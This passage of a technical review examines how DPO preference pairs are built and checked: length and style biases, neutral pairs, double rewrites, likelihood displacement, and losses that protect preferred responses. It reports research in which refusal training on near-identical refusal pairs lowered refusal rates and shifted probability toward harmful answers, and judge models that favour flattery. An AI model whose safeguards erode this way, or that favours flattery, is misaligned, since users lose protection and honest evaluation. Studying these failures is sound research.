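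Zhu also removed pairs whose length ratio was below 0.6 or above 1.5. This filter would have caught the skiing example, because in every possible pairing of GPT-4's rewrites, the preferred description is less than 0.6 times as long as the dispreferred one. But a dataset in which every preferred response is 1.4 times as long would still pass the filter, so limiting the ratio for each pair doesn't replace checking the average. Zhu didn't test the filter separately.

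### Pairs that differ only in what shouldn't matter

A developer can also leave a difference in style in place and add examples that teach the model to ignore it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) does this for reward models with a method called CROME, but does not test it with DPO.

CROME adds two kinds of pairs to an ordinary preference dataset. In the first, a language model makes an answer better or worse in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy. In the second, called neutral pairs, neither answer is better and the label is a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the rewards of the two answers, the loss for a tie is

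$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

This is smallest when the rewards are equal, where it is 0.693. A difference of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.127.

Paraphrasing an answer can produce a neutral pair, but it can also accidentally change the content. For example, turning numbered steps into a paragraph may blur their order. Another method is to rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style, though the content rarely matches perfectly. CROME's default method avoids rewriting. It takes two existing answers, such as two about the benefits of exercise, and places them under an unrelated question, such as how to repair a bicycle. Neither one answers the new question, so any remaining difference in length or polish should not affect their scores.

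All these kinds of neutral pairs improved robustness. The unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. A Gemma-2-9B reward model trained this way was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training. The content-matched rewrites did best on a version of the benchmark with paraphrased or otherwise altered text. Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, but this does not train the model that wrote them.

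The tie loss has a simple counterpart in DPO. If a dataset contains a pair twice, with the labels swapped in the second copy, the average DPO loss over both copies is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}$ with $\Delta$ replaced by the lead $m$. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so these copies have no effect. If training on other pairs later makes the model favour one of the two styles, the copies counteract that preference. Paraphrases would suit this better than answers to unrelated questions, since a target model hardly ever answers a question about bicycles with advice about exercise.

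### Why a rewrite changes more than one feature

When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it also tends to make the text more like its own usual writing. A model told to make a negative film review positive "and change nothing else" may also correct the spelling. Some features are also hard to change separately. For example, a more helpful answer usually has to include more information, which makes it longer.

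*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how a second rewrite can remove the first kind of error when measuring how much a reward model responds to a feature such as sentiment. Suppose the model adds one point for a positive review and subtracts half a point for typos. A negative review with typos scores 1.5, and its positive rewrite, now free of typos, scores 3. The difference of 1.5 overstates the effect of sentiment by half. Rewriting the positive version to be negative again gives a review without typos, which scores 2. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct difference of 1.

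Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the rewrite of text $y$ that gives the feature the value $w$, which is 0 or 1. For an original $y$ with the value $w$, the procedure is

$$y' = \text{Re}(y,\, 1-w), \qquad y'' = \text{Re}(y',\, w), \qquad \text{compare } y' \text{ with } y'',$$

and it leaves the original out of the comparison.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased if the unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature itself. Individual pairs may still contain accidental differences, which cancel out only on average.

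The first assumption is harder to meet for preference data. Typo correction meets it, because the rewriter corrects typos whichever way it changes the sentiment. Changes in length often don't. If making an answer more helpful adds 30 words and making it less helpful removes 30, the two responses still differ by 30 words after the second rewrite. $y''$ has also been rewritten twice and $y'$ only once, so any habit of the rewriter that grows stronger with each rewrite will be more pronounced in $y''$. Both texts now come from the rewriter, so the objection from Peng and colleagues applies again unless the rewriter is the target model. Reber and colleagues used the method to measure reward models, not to build pairs for DPO.

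### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to build pairs that differ mainly in one surface feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. They tested reward models and language models acting as judges, but again did not test DPO.

For each feature, they collected human preferences on 100 pairs and compared them with the models' choices. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases, and in over half of cases for jargon and vagueness. For lists, the models disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases, because people liked lists too. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time.

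They then retrained the reward models on new pairs. To make these, they took pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the dispreferred one, for example by filling it with jargon. This reduced the average disagreement to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

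Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, which follows from how they built the pairs. In every new pair the feature belongs to the worse response, so the model learns, for example, that lists are bad, whereas a tie would have taught it that they don't matter. GPT-4o also rewrote only the dispreferred responses. The first version of HA-DPO had the same imbalance with the labels reversed. Anyone who uses this recipe for DPO should also rewrite the preferred response, with an instruction that leaves the feature out.

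### Checks before training

A developer can find many of these problems by taking the pairs in which only one response has a given feature and counting how often that response is preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with 2,500 pairs from the data behind their reward models. The response with the feature was preferred 65.5% of the time for lists and 54.4% for jargon, whereas a balanced dataset would give about 50%. If 400 pairs differed in a feature, random variation would cause a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, so 65.5% would be a clear imbalance, while 54.4% could still be due to chance.

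The simplest test for length is to check how often the longer response is the preferred one. The figures for MultiPref imply that this happens about 73% of the time for pairs with a large difference in length. The average difference in length is also worth checking.

Several weak cues can add up, so it is worth combining them. The developer describes each response by a list $s$ of surface features, such as its length, its number of list items and exclamation marks, and whether it begins with a stock phrase, as refusals often do. They present the two responses in random order and fit

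$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma\big(v^\top (s_1 - s_2)\big),$$

where $v$ holds one weight per feature. If this model predicts the label on unseen pairs much better than half the time, the target model could do so too. The largest weights show where to look, provided that the features are on comparable scales.

Repeating these tests for each type of prompt can detect differences that cancel out over the whole dataset. For example, preferred responses might be longer for mathematics and shorter for image descriptions. A model could still learn both patterns, because it can tell from the prompt which one applies.

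Counting stylistic features misses differences that nobody thought to list. A broader test is to show a language model both responses without the prompt or image and ask it to guess which one is preferred. For image descriptions, accuracy far above 50% suggests that the wording reveals the answer, though the model may also guess correctly because some false claims are implausible even without the image. The log-likelihood plots from HA-DPO serve the same purpose with less work.

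To test the reviser, a developer can change a feature in a few hundred responses, change it back, and compare the results with the originals. When Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment, the scores from a reward model did not return to their original distribution. Any consistent difference that remains comes from the reviser, and it would also appear in a pair where only one response was edited.

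If the pairs are meant to teach brevity, length should predict the label, so a failed check doesn't always need correcting. If the preferred descriptions are shorter only because they lack the false claims, the developer can add true details to some of them until the average lengths match.

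## Why can training on closely matched pairs fail?

A pair matched in length and style can still train a model badly. In likelihood displacement, the preferred response loses probability along with the dispreferred one. Training can also fail when a reviser writes text that the target model would almost never produce, because DPO may barely increase that text's probability.

### Both responses can lose probability

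Suppose the target model answers the question about the restaurants with "Three are in Paris" 50% of the time, "Two are in Paris" 40% of the time, and something else 10% of the time. After some training on this pair, the figures are 30%, 10% and 60%. The preferred response's log-ratio is $\ln(0.30/0.50) = -0.51$, and the dispreferred response's is $\ln(0.10/0.40) = -1.39$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the lead is 0.088, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.650 even though the model now gives the preferred answer less often.

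Whether this is harmful depends on where the lost probability went. The model is no worse if the other 60% is on "There are three", but it is worse if that 60% is on "All five are in Paris". The loss is 0.650 in both cases, because it is computed only from the two responses in the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the harmless kind of displacement benign and the harmful kind catastrophic in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

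Recent measurements also show preferred responses becoming less likely during DPO. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium over 1,000 passes through 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for dispreferred ones. GPT-2 Medium is a very old model and 1,000 passes is far more than normal, but the preferred average had already fallen to −281 by pass 100. In vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) found that DPO briefly raised the preferred response's log-ratio, then lowered it for the rest of training. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), the lost probability tends to move to outputs that the model already rated as highly likely.

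Yuan and colleagues derived a condition for when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the changes are approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The preferred response becomes more likely only if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and they point in similar directions, with an overlap of 1.6. The preferred response then changes by $-0.6C$ and the dispreferred one by $-2.4C$, so the lead grows while both fall. Yuan and colleagues often found the dispreferred gradient to be the longer one in practice. Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, which is why close matching can be a risk.

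### What happens after the first differing word

According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed in 2024 that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses when the two responses in each pair differ by only a few edits. Using the same assumptions, Yuan and colleagues calculated the effect for two responses that differ in a single word in the middle.

The shared opening cancels out in the loss. Training works as intended at the word that differs. "Three" and "two" follow the same text, so the model can make one more likely and the other less likely.

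When two responses differ only in one number, the words after it are the same in both. Training pushes the probability of each of these words up after the right number and down after the wrong one, but the two pushes aren't equally strong. If a word has probability $p$, a step that raises its log-probability raises the word's score in proportion to $1 - p$, so the model changes little where it is already confident. The argument assumes that each later word is at least as likely after the right beginning as after the wrong one. For example, if a word has probability 0.9 after the right number and 0.6 after the wrong one, the push up is 0.1 and the push down is 0.4. If both pushes carry over fully between the two nearly identical contexts, the net effect is −0.3, and the word becomes less likely in the preferred response too.

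These losses add up over a long ending. Suppose the model initially gave both numbers equal probability and has only one alternative to that later word. For every 1 that the right number gains in log-probability, the later word then loses 0.06 in the preferred response, so seventeen such words are enough to cancel the gain. This makes cancellation more likely when the correction is near the start of a long answer than when it is at the end.

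The effect is larger when the later words depend more on the correction. The words "are in Paris" are about as likely after "two" as after "three", so the pushes nearly balance. In a calculation, the next line may make sense only after the right number, and then the imbalance is large.

Yuan and colleagues tested this prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. When both ended in "sentiment", it became less likely, and when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement", its probability fell further. The responses were artificial and the model was tiny, but the results follow the predicted order. Ending both responses soon after they differ, as SENTINEL does, should reduce the problem. BMC's extra weight for edited words may also help by strengthening the gain where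 the responses differ.

### Similarity as the model represents it

Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one prompt and one-token responses, so shortening the responses isn't a complete solution. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then used DPO on a single pair. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but it went mainly to variants such as lower-case "yes".

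Yuan and colleagues had proved that DPO raises the probability of the preferred response in the one-token case. But their proof assumes that only the model's last layer is trained and that the model starts with several equally likely tokens. Neither assumption held in these experiments.

Razin and colleagues attribute the shift to "Yes" to how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of this embedding and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred one's. In a two-dimensional toy example, "No" is $(-1, 0)$, "Never" is $(-1.5, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(1, 0)$, so "No" minus "Never" is $(0.5, -1)$. Adding this difference to the embedding changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by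 +0.5. The subtraction cancels most of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and what remains favours "Yes".

For longer responses, they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and dispreferred response, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

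A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, so displacement should be worse. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. In all three models tested, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell more as the score increased. In the groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely.

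Edit distance did not predict displacement in the same test. This is only weak evidence against the claim that few edits cause displacement, because UltraFeedback's responses were written separately. Even in the closest sixth of its pairs, Jiang and colleagues measured an average normalised distance of 0.57, so at most one of the five groups can have contained many lightly edited pairs.

The score also depends on length. If the two sums are identical, the score is 0. If the dispreferred response is twice as long and its sum is double the preferred response's, the score is $+\|H_w\|^2$. If its length and sum are half the preferred response's, the score is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|H_w\|^2$. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs in their data often had a longer dispreferred response. Degrading a response by adding false details, as POVID does, tends to produce such pairs.

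### When refusal training reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, each model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to other responses and used a reward model to break ties.

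After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training that made the dispreferred refusal less likely also made the preferred one less likely, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

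Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores instead made both models refuse more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

From this, Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pairs with sufficiently distinct responses. But the experiment is better evidence against pairs without an important difference than against matched pairs, which differ little in wording. Two refusals ranked by a reward model do not differ in anything the training was meant to teach. A matched pair for this purpose would contain one refusal and one harmful answer, and such pairs tended to have lower scores.

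This doesn't show that minimal edits are safe, however. CHES adds up the embeddings of all tokens, so two long answers that differ by one number may well score high even when the difference matters. The calculation by Yuan and colleagues gives a separate reason for concern about such pairs. But TPR's pairs greatly reduced hallucinations under ordinary DPO, and BMC's revised pairs beat the originals at every edit distance, so close matching doesn't always cause serious harm. Developers can check for problems by recording the log-probability of the preferred responses during training. If it falls, they can sample from the model to see what has replaced those responses.

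### Losses that protect the preferred response

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the notation used here, the loss as Yuan and colleagues give it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\log \sigma\Big(m - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\rho(y_w)\big)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the preferred response has gained probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. In the restaurant example, where its probability fell from 50% to 30%, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a penalty of 0.26 and a loss of 0.781. This is higher than the 0.693 at the start, so the model can no longer lower the loss that way. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts, the preferred responses became more likely under DPO-Positive and less likely under DPO.

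The penalty depends only on the response's total log-probability. If 20 unimportant words each gain 0.1 in log-probability and the decisive word loses 2, the total is unchanged, so there is no penalty. Fodeh and colleagues therefore apply the protection to individual tokens. Their method, TAB-PO, adds a fine-tuning term for each preferred-response token whose probability is below a threshold.

Their data are a good test because the pairs are very closely matched. The task is to extract structured records from text, and the dispreferred response is the correct set of records with one error introduced, such as a label that the model often confuses with the right one. The table shows how preference training changed the fine-tuned model's F1, which combines precision and recall, for the main labels in a dataset of clinical communication. Each figure is an average over three runs.

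| Model | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.3 | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.1 | −3.6 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.7 | −1.6 | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.4 | +3.4 | +6.6 |

DPO made three of these five models worse, and DPO-Positive noticeably improved only the smallest. These results are consistent with the concern about decisive tokens, but F1 alone can't show whether those tokens lost probability. TAB-PO also trains the model further on correct labels, which could explain some of its lead.

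D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that a fall in the preferred response's probability can be welcome when the target model already writes something better. They propose two losses, with $r_w = \beta\rho(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\rho(y_l)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero rewards a rise in the preferred response and a fall in the dispreferred one separately. Its first step points in the same direction as DPO's, so it can't rule out displacement. After that, DPO still weights the two responses equally, while APO-zero reduces the weight on each response as that response moves away from its starting point. At $r_w = -0.5$ and $r_l = -3$, APO-zero's upward push on the preferred response has a weight of 0.235, and its downward push on the dispreferred one has a weight of 0.045.

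APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the dispreferred one more. At first it lowers only the dispreferred response. Once a gap has opened between the two, it also starts to lower the preferred response, while keeping it ahead.

The choice of training objective depends on how the preferred response compares with what the target model already writes. APO-zero suits CLAIR pairs because a stronger model's correction of the target model's answer is normally better than the original, and the benchmark results supported this choice. APO-down suits a strong model trained on scored responses from weaker models, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. If a developer makes pairs by degrading the target model's good answers, the preferred response is about as good as what the model usually writes. DPO-Positive seems a better fit there because it adds a penalty only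 when the preferred response's probability falls below its starting value.

On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and like APO-down later, so a developer using it may get either effect, depending on when training stops.

Protecting against displacement can also lower performance. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared several losses for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Ordinary DPO scored 9.4 and 16.8 on two measures of alignment, while DPO with an added likelihood term for the preferred response scored 4.3 and 8.5. The paper also argues against filtering out pairs that are difficult or cause displacement, and reports better results from a curriculum that keeps them. These findings are compatible with the refusal experiment, since Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where many different responses are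 acceptable.

### Revisions that the model would almost never write

In CLAIR pairs, the target model assigns a high probability to the dispreferred response, which it wrote, and a low probability to the preferred response, which is GPT-4-turbo's revision. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that training made the revision more likely relative to the original, but it remained the less likely response.

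Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO in general has trouble learning revised responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Its underlying objective penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. A response with probability $p$ under the model and $q$ under the reference model adds $p \log(p/q)$ to that distance, and for a fixed $p$ this term grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Language models never give a text exactly zero probability, so in practice unlikely revisions are hard but not impossible to learn.

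The loss gradient can also shrink before such a response becomes likely. Suppose a reviser's phrase has a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. Training raises it to $e^{-8}$ and lowers the log-probability of the original phrase by 10. The gap between the log-ratios is now 22, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the weighting factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, but the model would write the new phrase only about once in 3,000 attempts.

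OPA-DPO addresses this problem by making the corrected answers likely under the model before DPO begins. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images, and GPT-4V makes minimal corrections to any false sentences. OPA-DPO then fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 on these corrected answers and on reference answers from an existing dataset. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, so DPO measures change from a model under which the corrections are already likely.

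Yang, Luo and colleagues checked the log-probabilities of 200 heavily revised responses. DPO alone hardly changed them, whereas fine-tuning followed by DPO clearly raised them. The trained 7-billion-parameter model's distance per token from the original was 0.039 after DPO alone, 0.276 after fine-tuning and 0.371 after both stages, so fine-tuning accounted for most of the movement in the full procedure.

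The next table shows the share of responses that contained hallucinations after training on 4,800 examples. "DPO" here includes two additions to the loss, one that makes the model attend to the image and one that protects the preferred response.

| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
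| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

Using both stages roughly halved the rates compared with either stage alone. But DPO alone worked fairly well, even though it hardly raised the probability of the revised text. It may have taught the model to avoid the false statements without teaching it to write the corrections, which is enough if the model can already produce a true statement instead.

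Some of the improvement came from more cautious responses. The 7B model initially mentioned 51.6% of the objects in the image. Fine-tuning raised this share to 52.8%, but DPO then lowered it to 47.9%.

Displacement can still occur after fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned this way before their one-token experiments, and probability still shifted from "No" to "Yes". OPA-DPO's loss includes the term $-\log\sigma(r_w)$, which rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. Without this term, the 7B model got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence in 6.7% of its image descriptions, compared with 0.6% with it.

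## How much does pair quality change the trained model?

Pair quality can mean that the two responses are close to each other, that the intended difference between them is large, or that the preferred response is good in itself. For example, the correct, preferred answer "Three are in Paris" is very close to the wrong answer "Two are in Paris". Changing the wrong answer to "None of them are even in France" makes the intended difference larger, and expanding the correct one into a helpful paragraph makes the preferred response better, but both changes also make the two responses less close. Most experiments change at least two of these properties at once.

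### Four datasets and five losses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on their CLAIR revisions and on the three other datasets they had built from the same 32,000 prompts. They used five losses: DPO, the two APO losses, a paired version of KTO, and ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Each run made 18 passes through the data and saved a checkpoint after each pass. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions. The table uses figures from the 2025 journal version of the paper and gives the gain in percentage points for the best of the 18 checkpoints, first for June and then for August.

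| Loss | CLAIR revisions | Judged samples from Llama | Judged responses from other models | Fresh GPT-4-turbo answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | 7.65 / 5.95 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 0.80 / 4.65 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| APO-down | −1.05 / −1.20 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −6.50 / 1.65 |
| DPO | 0.55 / 5.05 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 1.10 / 4.30 | −5.00 / −3.10 |
| Paired KTO | 2.15 / 4.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.20 / 2.25 |
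| Fine-tuning | 0.95 / 2.70 | 0.65 / 4.20 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 2.45 / 5.05 |

(The −1.95 must be a misprint or belong to a different average, because the paper gives a mean of −1.63 over the same checkpoints.)

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo, but it required APO-zero, a loss that raises the probability of the preferred response. With plain DPO, training on the judged samples from Llama produced a gain of 4.00 points, compared with 0.55 for the revisions. Changing the loss moved the result for the CLAIR pairs by 8.7 points, almost as much as changing the dataset did under APO-zero.

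On the August questions, the CLAIR pairs' lead shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6, and DPO gave nearly the same result for revisions and judged samples. Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test itself also inflates every figure in the table. The scores for CLAIR with APO-zero had a standard deviation of 1.98 points across checkpoints. If that variation were pure noise, the best of 18 checkpoints would beat the average by about 3.6 points.

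The averages over all checkpoints are safer to compare. CLAIR with APO-zero still leads, with average gains of 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August, compared with at most 1.60 and 3.52 for any other dataset. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, however, judged samples from Llama raised the score by up to 7.63 points and the CLAIR revisions by only 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers and they could run it on every checkpoint.

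The best evidence that closeness matters comes from comparing the revisions with the fresh answers. In both datasets, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response and Llama's own answer was the dispreferred one, yet DPO on the fresh answers lowered the June score by at least 5.00 points at every checkpoint. Fine-tuning on the fresh answers gained 2.45 points, more than fine-tuning on the revisions, so the answers themselves weren't bad. Likelihood displacement doesn't explain the loss either, because the log-probabilities of held-out responses moved in much the same way for both datasets. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think that Llama learned differences unrelated to quality, but they don't identify them.

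### Reward margin relative to distance

Huang and Goyal combine closeness and the intended difference into one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs each have a reward margin of 0.02, which makes the numerator 0.005. If the first pair has an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 40, its DCRM is 0.005/441, or about 0.000011. If the second has an edit distance of 40 and a log-probability difference of 4, its DCRM is 0.005/45, or about 0.00011. Both distances are ten times smaller for the second pair, and its DCRM is 9.8 times higher.

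The formula seems less suited to very small edits. A pair with a tenth of that reward margin, one changed token and a log-probability difference of 1 would score about 0.00017, higher than both. When two responses are this similar, a tiny error in the reward model can change which pair scores highest. Huang and Goyal developed the measure on separately sampled responses, where such pairs hardly ever occur.

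Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT were trained on datasets with different average DCRM values. DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, so it accounts for about a third of the variation. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. These figures don't prove that closer pairs caused the gains, because some of the closest pairs were also on-policy.

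Re-pairing existing responses to get the highest DCRM is a better test.

| Target model | Pool of responses | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: original → re-paired | Arena-Hard: original → re-paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | its own | 22.36 → 22.41 | 16.67 → 16.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral | 15.49 → 17.42 | 10.42 → 10.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | Gemma and Mistral | 14.13 → 16.82 | 10.55 → 11.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | its own | 22.80 → 24.77 | 18.88 → 20.25 |
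| Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral | 19.43 → 21.73 | 16.03 → 16.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma and Mistral | 20.01 → 24.53 | 13.61 → 19.17 |

The largest gains, for the mixed pool with Llama-3.2-1B, are hard to interpret because re-pairing also increased the reward margin. The original dataset had one response from each model, whereas re-pairing could choose among several. The other pools are more informative because re-pairing reduced both the edit distance and the reward margin. For Llama-3.2-1B with the Mistral pool, the average edit distance fell from 526 to 339 tokens and the margin from 0.0213 to 0.0178, yet the win rate rose by 2.3 points. A win rate near 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this gain could be chance, although the direction was the same in all six rows.

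Pairing similar responses helped little when they lacked an intended difference. Huang and Goyal paired the closest of Llama-2's own responses and ignored the margin, and training on those pairs raised the win rate only from 12.57% to 14.81%.

The pairs in which Gemma's response was always labelled as preferred to Mistral's had the lowest DCRM. Huang and Goyal conclude that training on these pairs made the models worse, but the benchmark results are mixed. The next table compares these fixed labels with the reward model's labels on the same responses.

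| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B: before | Fixed labels | Scored labels | Llama-3.2-1B: before | Fixed labels | Scored labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 12.57 | 13.26 | 14.13 | 14.15 | 10.31 | 20.01 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 10.43 | 8.99 | 11.51 | 15.34 | 8.20 | 21.61 |
| MT-Bench | 5.41 | 5.24 | 5.52 | 4.66 | 4.54 | 5.01 |
| Arena-Hard | 8.90 | 6.68 | 10.55 | 10.88 | 14.94 | 13.61 |

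Fixed labels lowered six of the eight scores and raised two, including a clear gain for Llama-3.2-1B on Arena-Hard. The comparison with scored labels is more convincing, because they did better than fixed labels in seven of eight cases. The texts, and therefore the distances, are the same in both cases, so the gain must come from the roughly 30% of labels that changed.

GPT-4o-mini also compared each trained model's answers with the same model's answers before training. Of the most prominent differences in Llama-2's answers, only 18.8% were improvements in relevant qualities such as helpfulness after training on fixed labels, compared with 28.7% after training on scored labels.

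### Close pairs of right and wrong solutions

In mathematics, a developer can hold the intended difference nearly constant, because every pair can contrast a right answer with a wrong one. *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses this to choose closely matched pairs. In its method, PCPO, the target model writes 16 solutions to each problem. For each wrong solution, PCPO finds the right solutions with the smallest edit distance from it, then compares token probabilities to choose among them.

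The comparison uses the tokens that the two solutions share. If the model gives a shared token the probability $p_w$ in the right solution and $p_l$ in the wrong one, the token's consistency is

$$c = e^{-|\log p_w - \log p_l|},$$

which is simply the smaller probability divided by the larger. A token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 has a consistency of 0.67. The sum of these values, divided by the length of the wrong solution, is the score of the pair.

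In one problem, the task is to work out what Maria pays for DVDs from three shops, two of which give a 15% discount. The target model wrote two right solutions and two wrong ones that miscalculate the discount as $45 instead of $39.60. One right and one wrong solution start with Maria and the number of DVDs she bought, and the other two start with "At Store A". Pairs that start the same way score 0.791 and 0.793, compared with 0.525 and 0.559 for pairs that start differently. PCPO therefore produces two pairs with similar wording but different arithmetic.

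Yang, Ren and colleagues also isolated the choice of pairs by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain DPO. The table shows its accuracy after two rounds.

| Test | Before training | Right and wrong solutions paired at random | Pairs chosen by PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| MATH-500 | 30.8% | 30.0% | 31.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.1% | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| AMC23 | 10.0% | 0% | 7.5% |

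On GSM8K's grade-school problems, training on pairs of right and wrong answers raised the score by about 10 points, and matching the pairs more closely added another 0.2. On the harder tests, random pairs made the model slightly worse, and PCPO's pairs mostly avoided this decline. The differences are small, though. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so its scores have a standard error of about 2 points, and the 7.5% on AMC23 is three problems out of 40.

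PCPO may also reduce likelihood displacement, although this experiment doesn't test that. In the calculation by Yuan and colleagues, a shared word loses probability in the preferred response when it is much more likely after the right beginning than after the wrong one. PCPO favours pairs in which the shared words have similar probabilities in both responses.

### Can two weak responses improve a stronger model?

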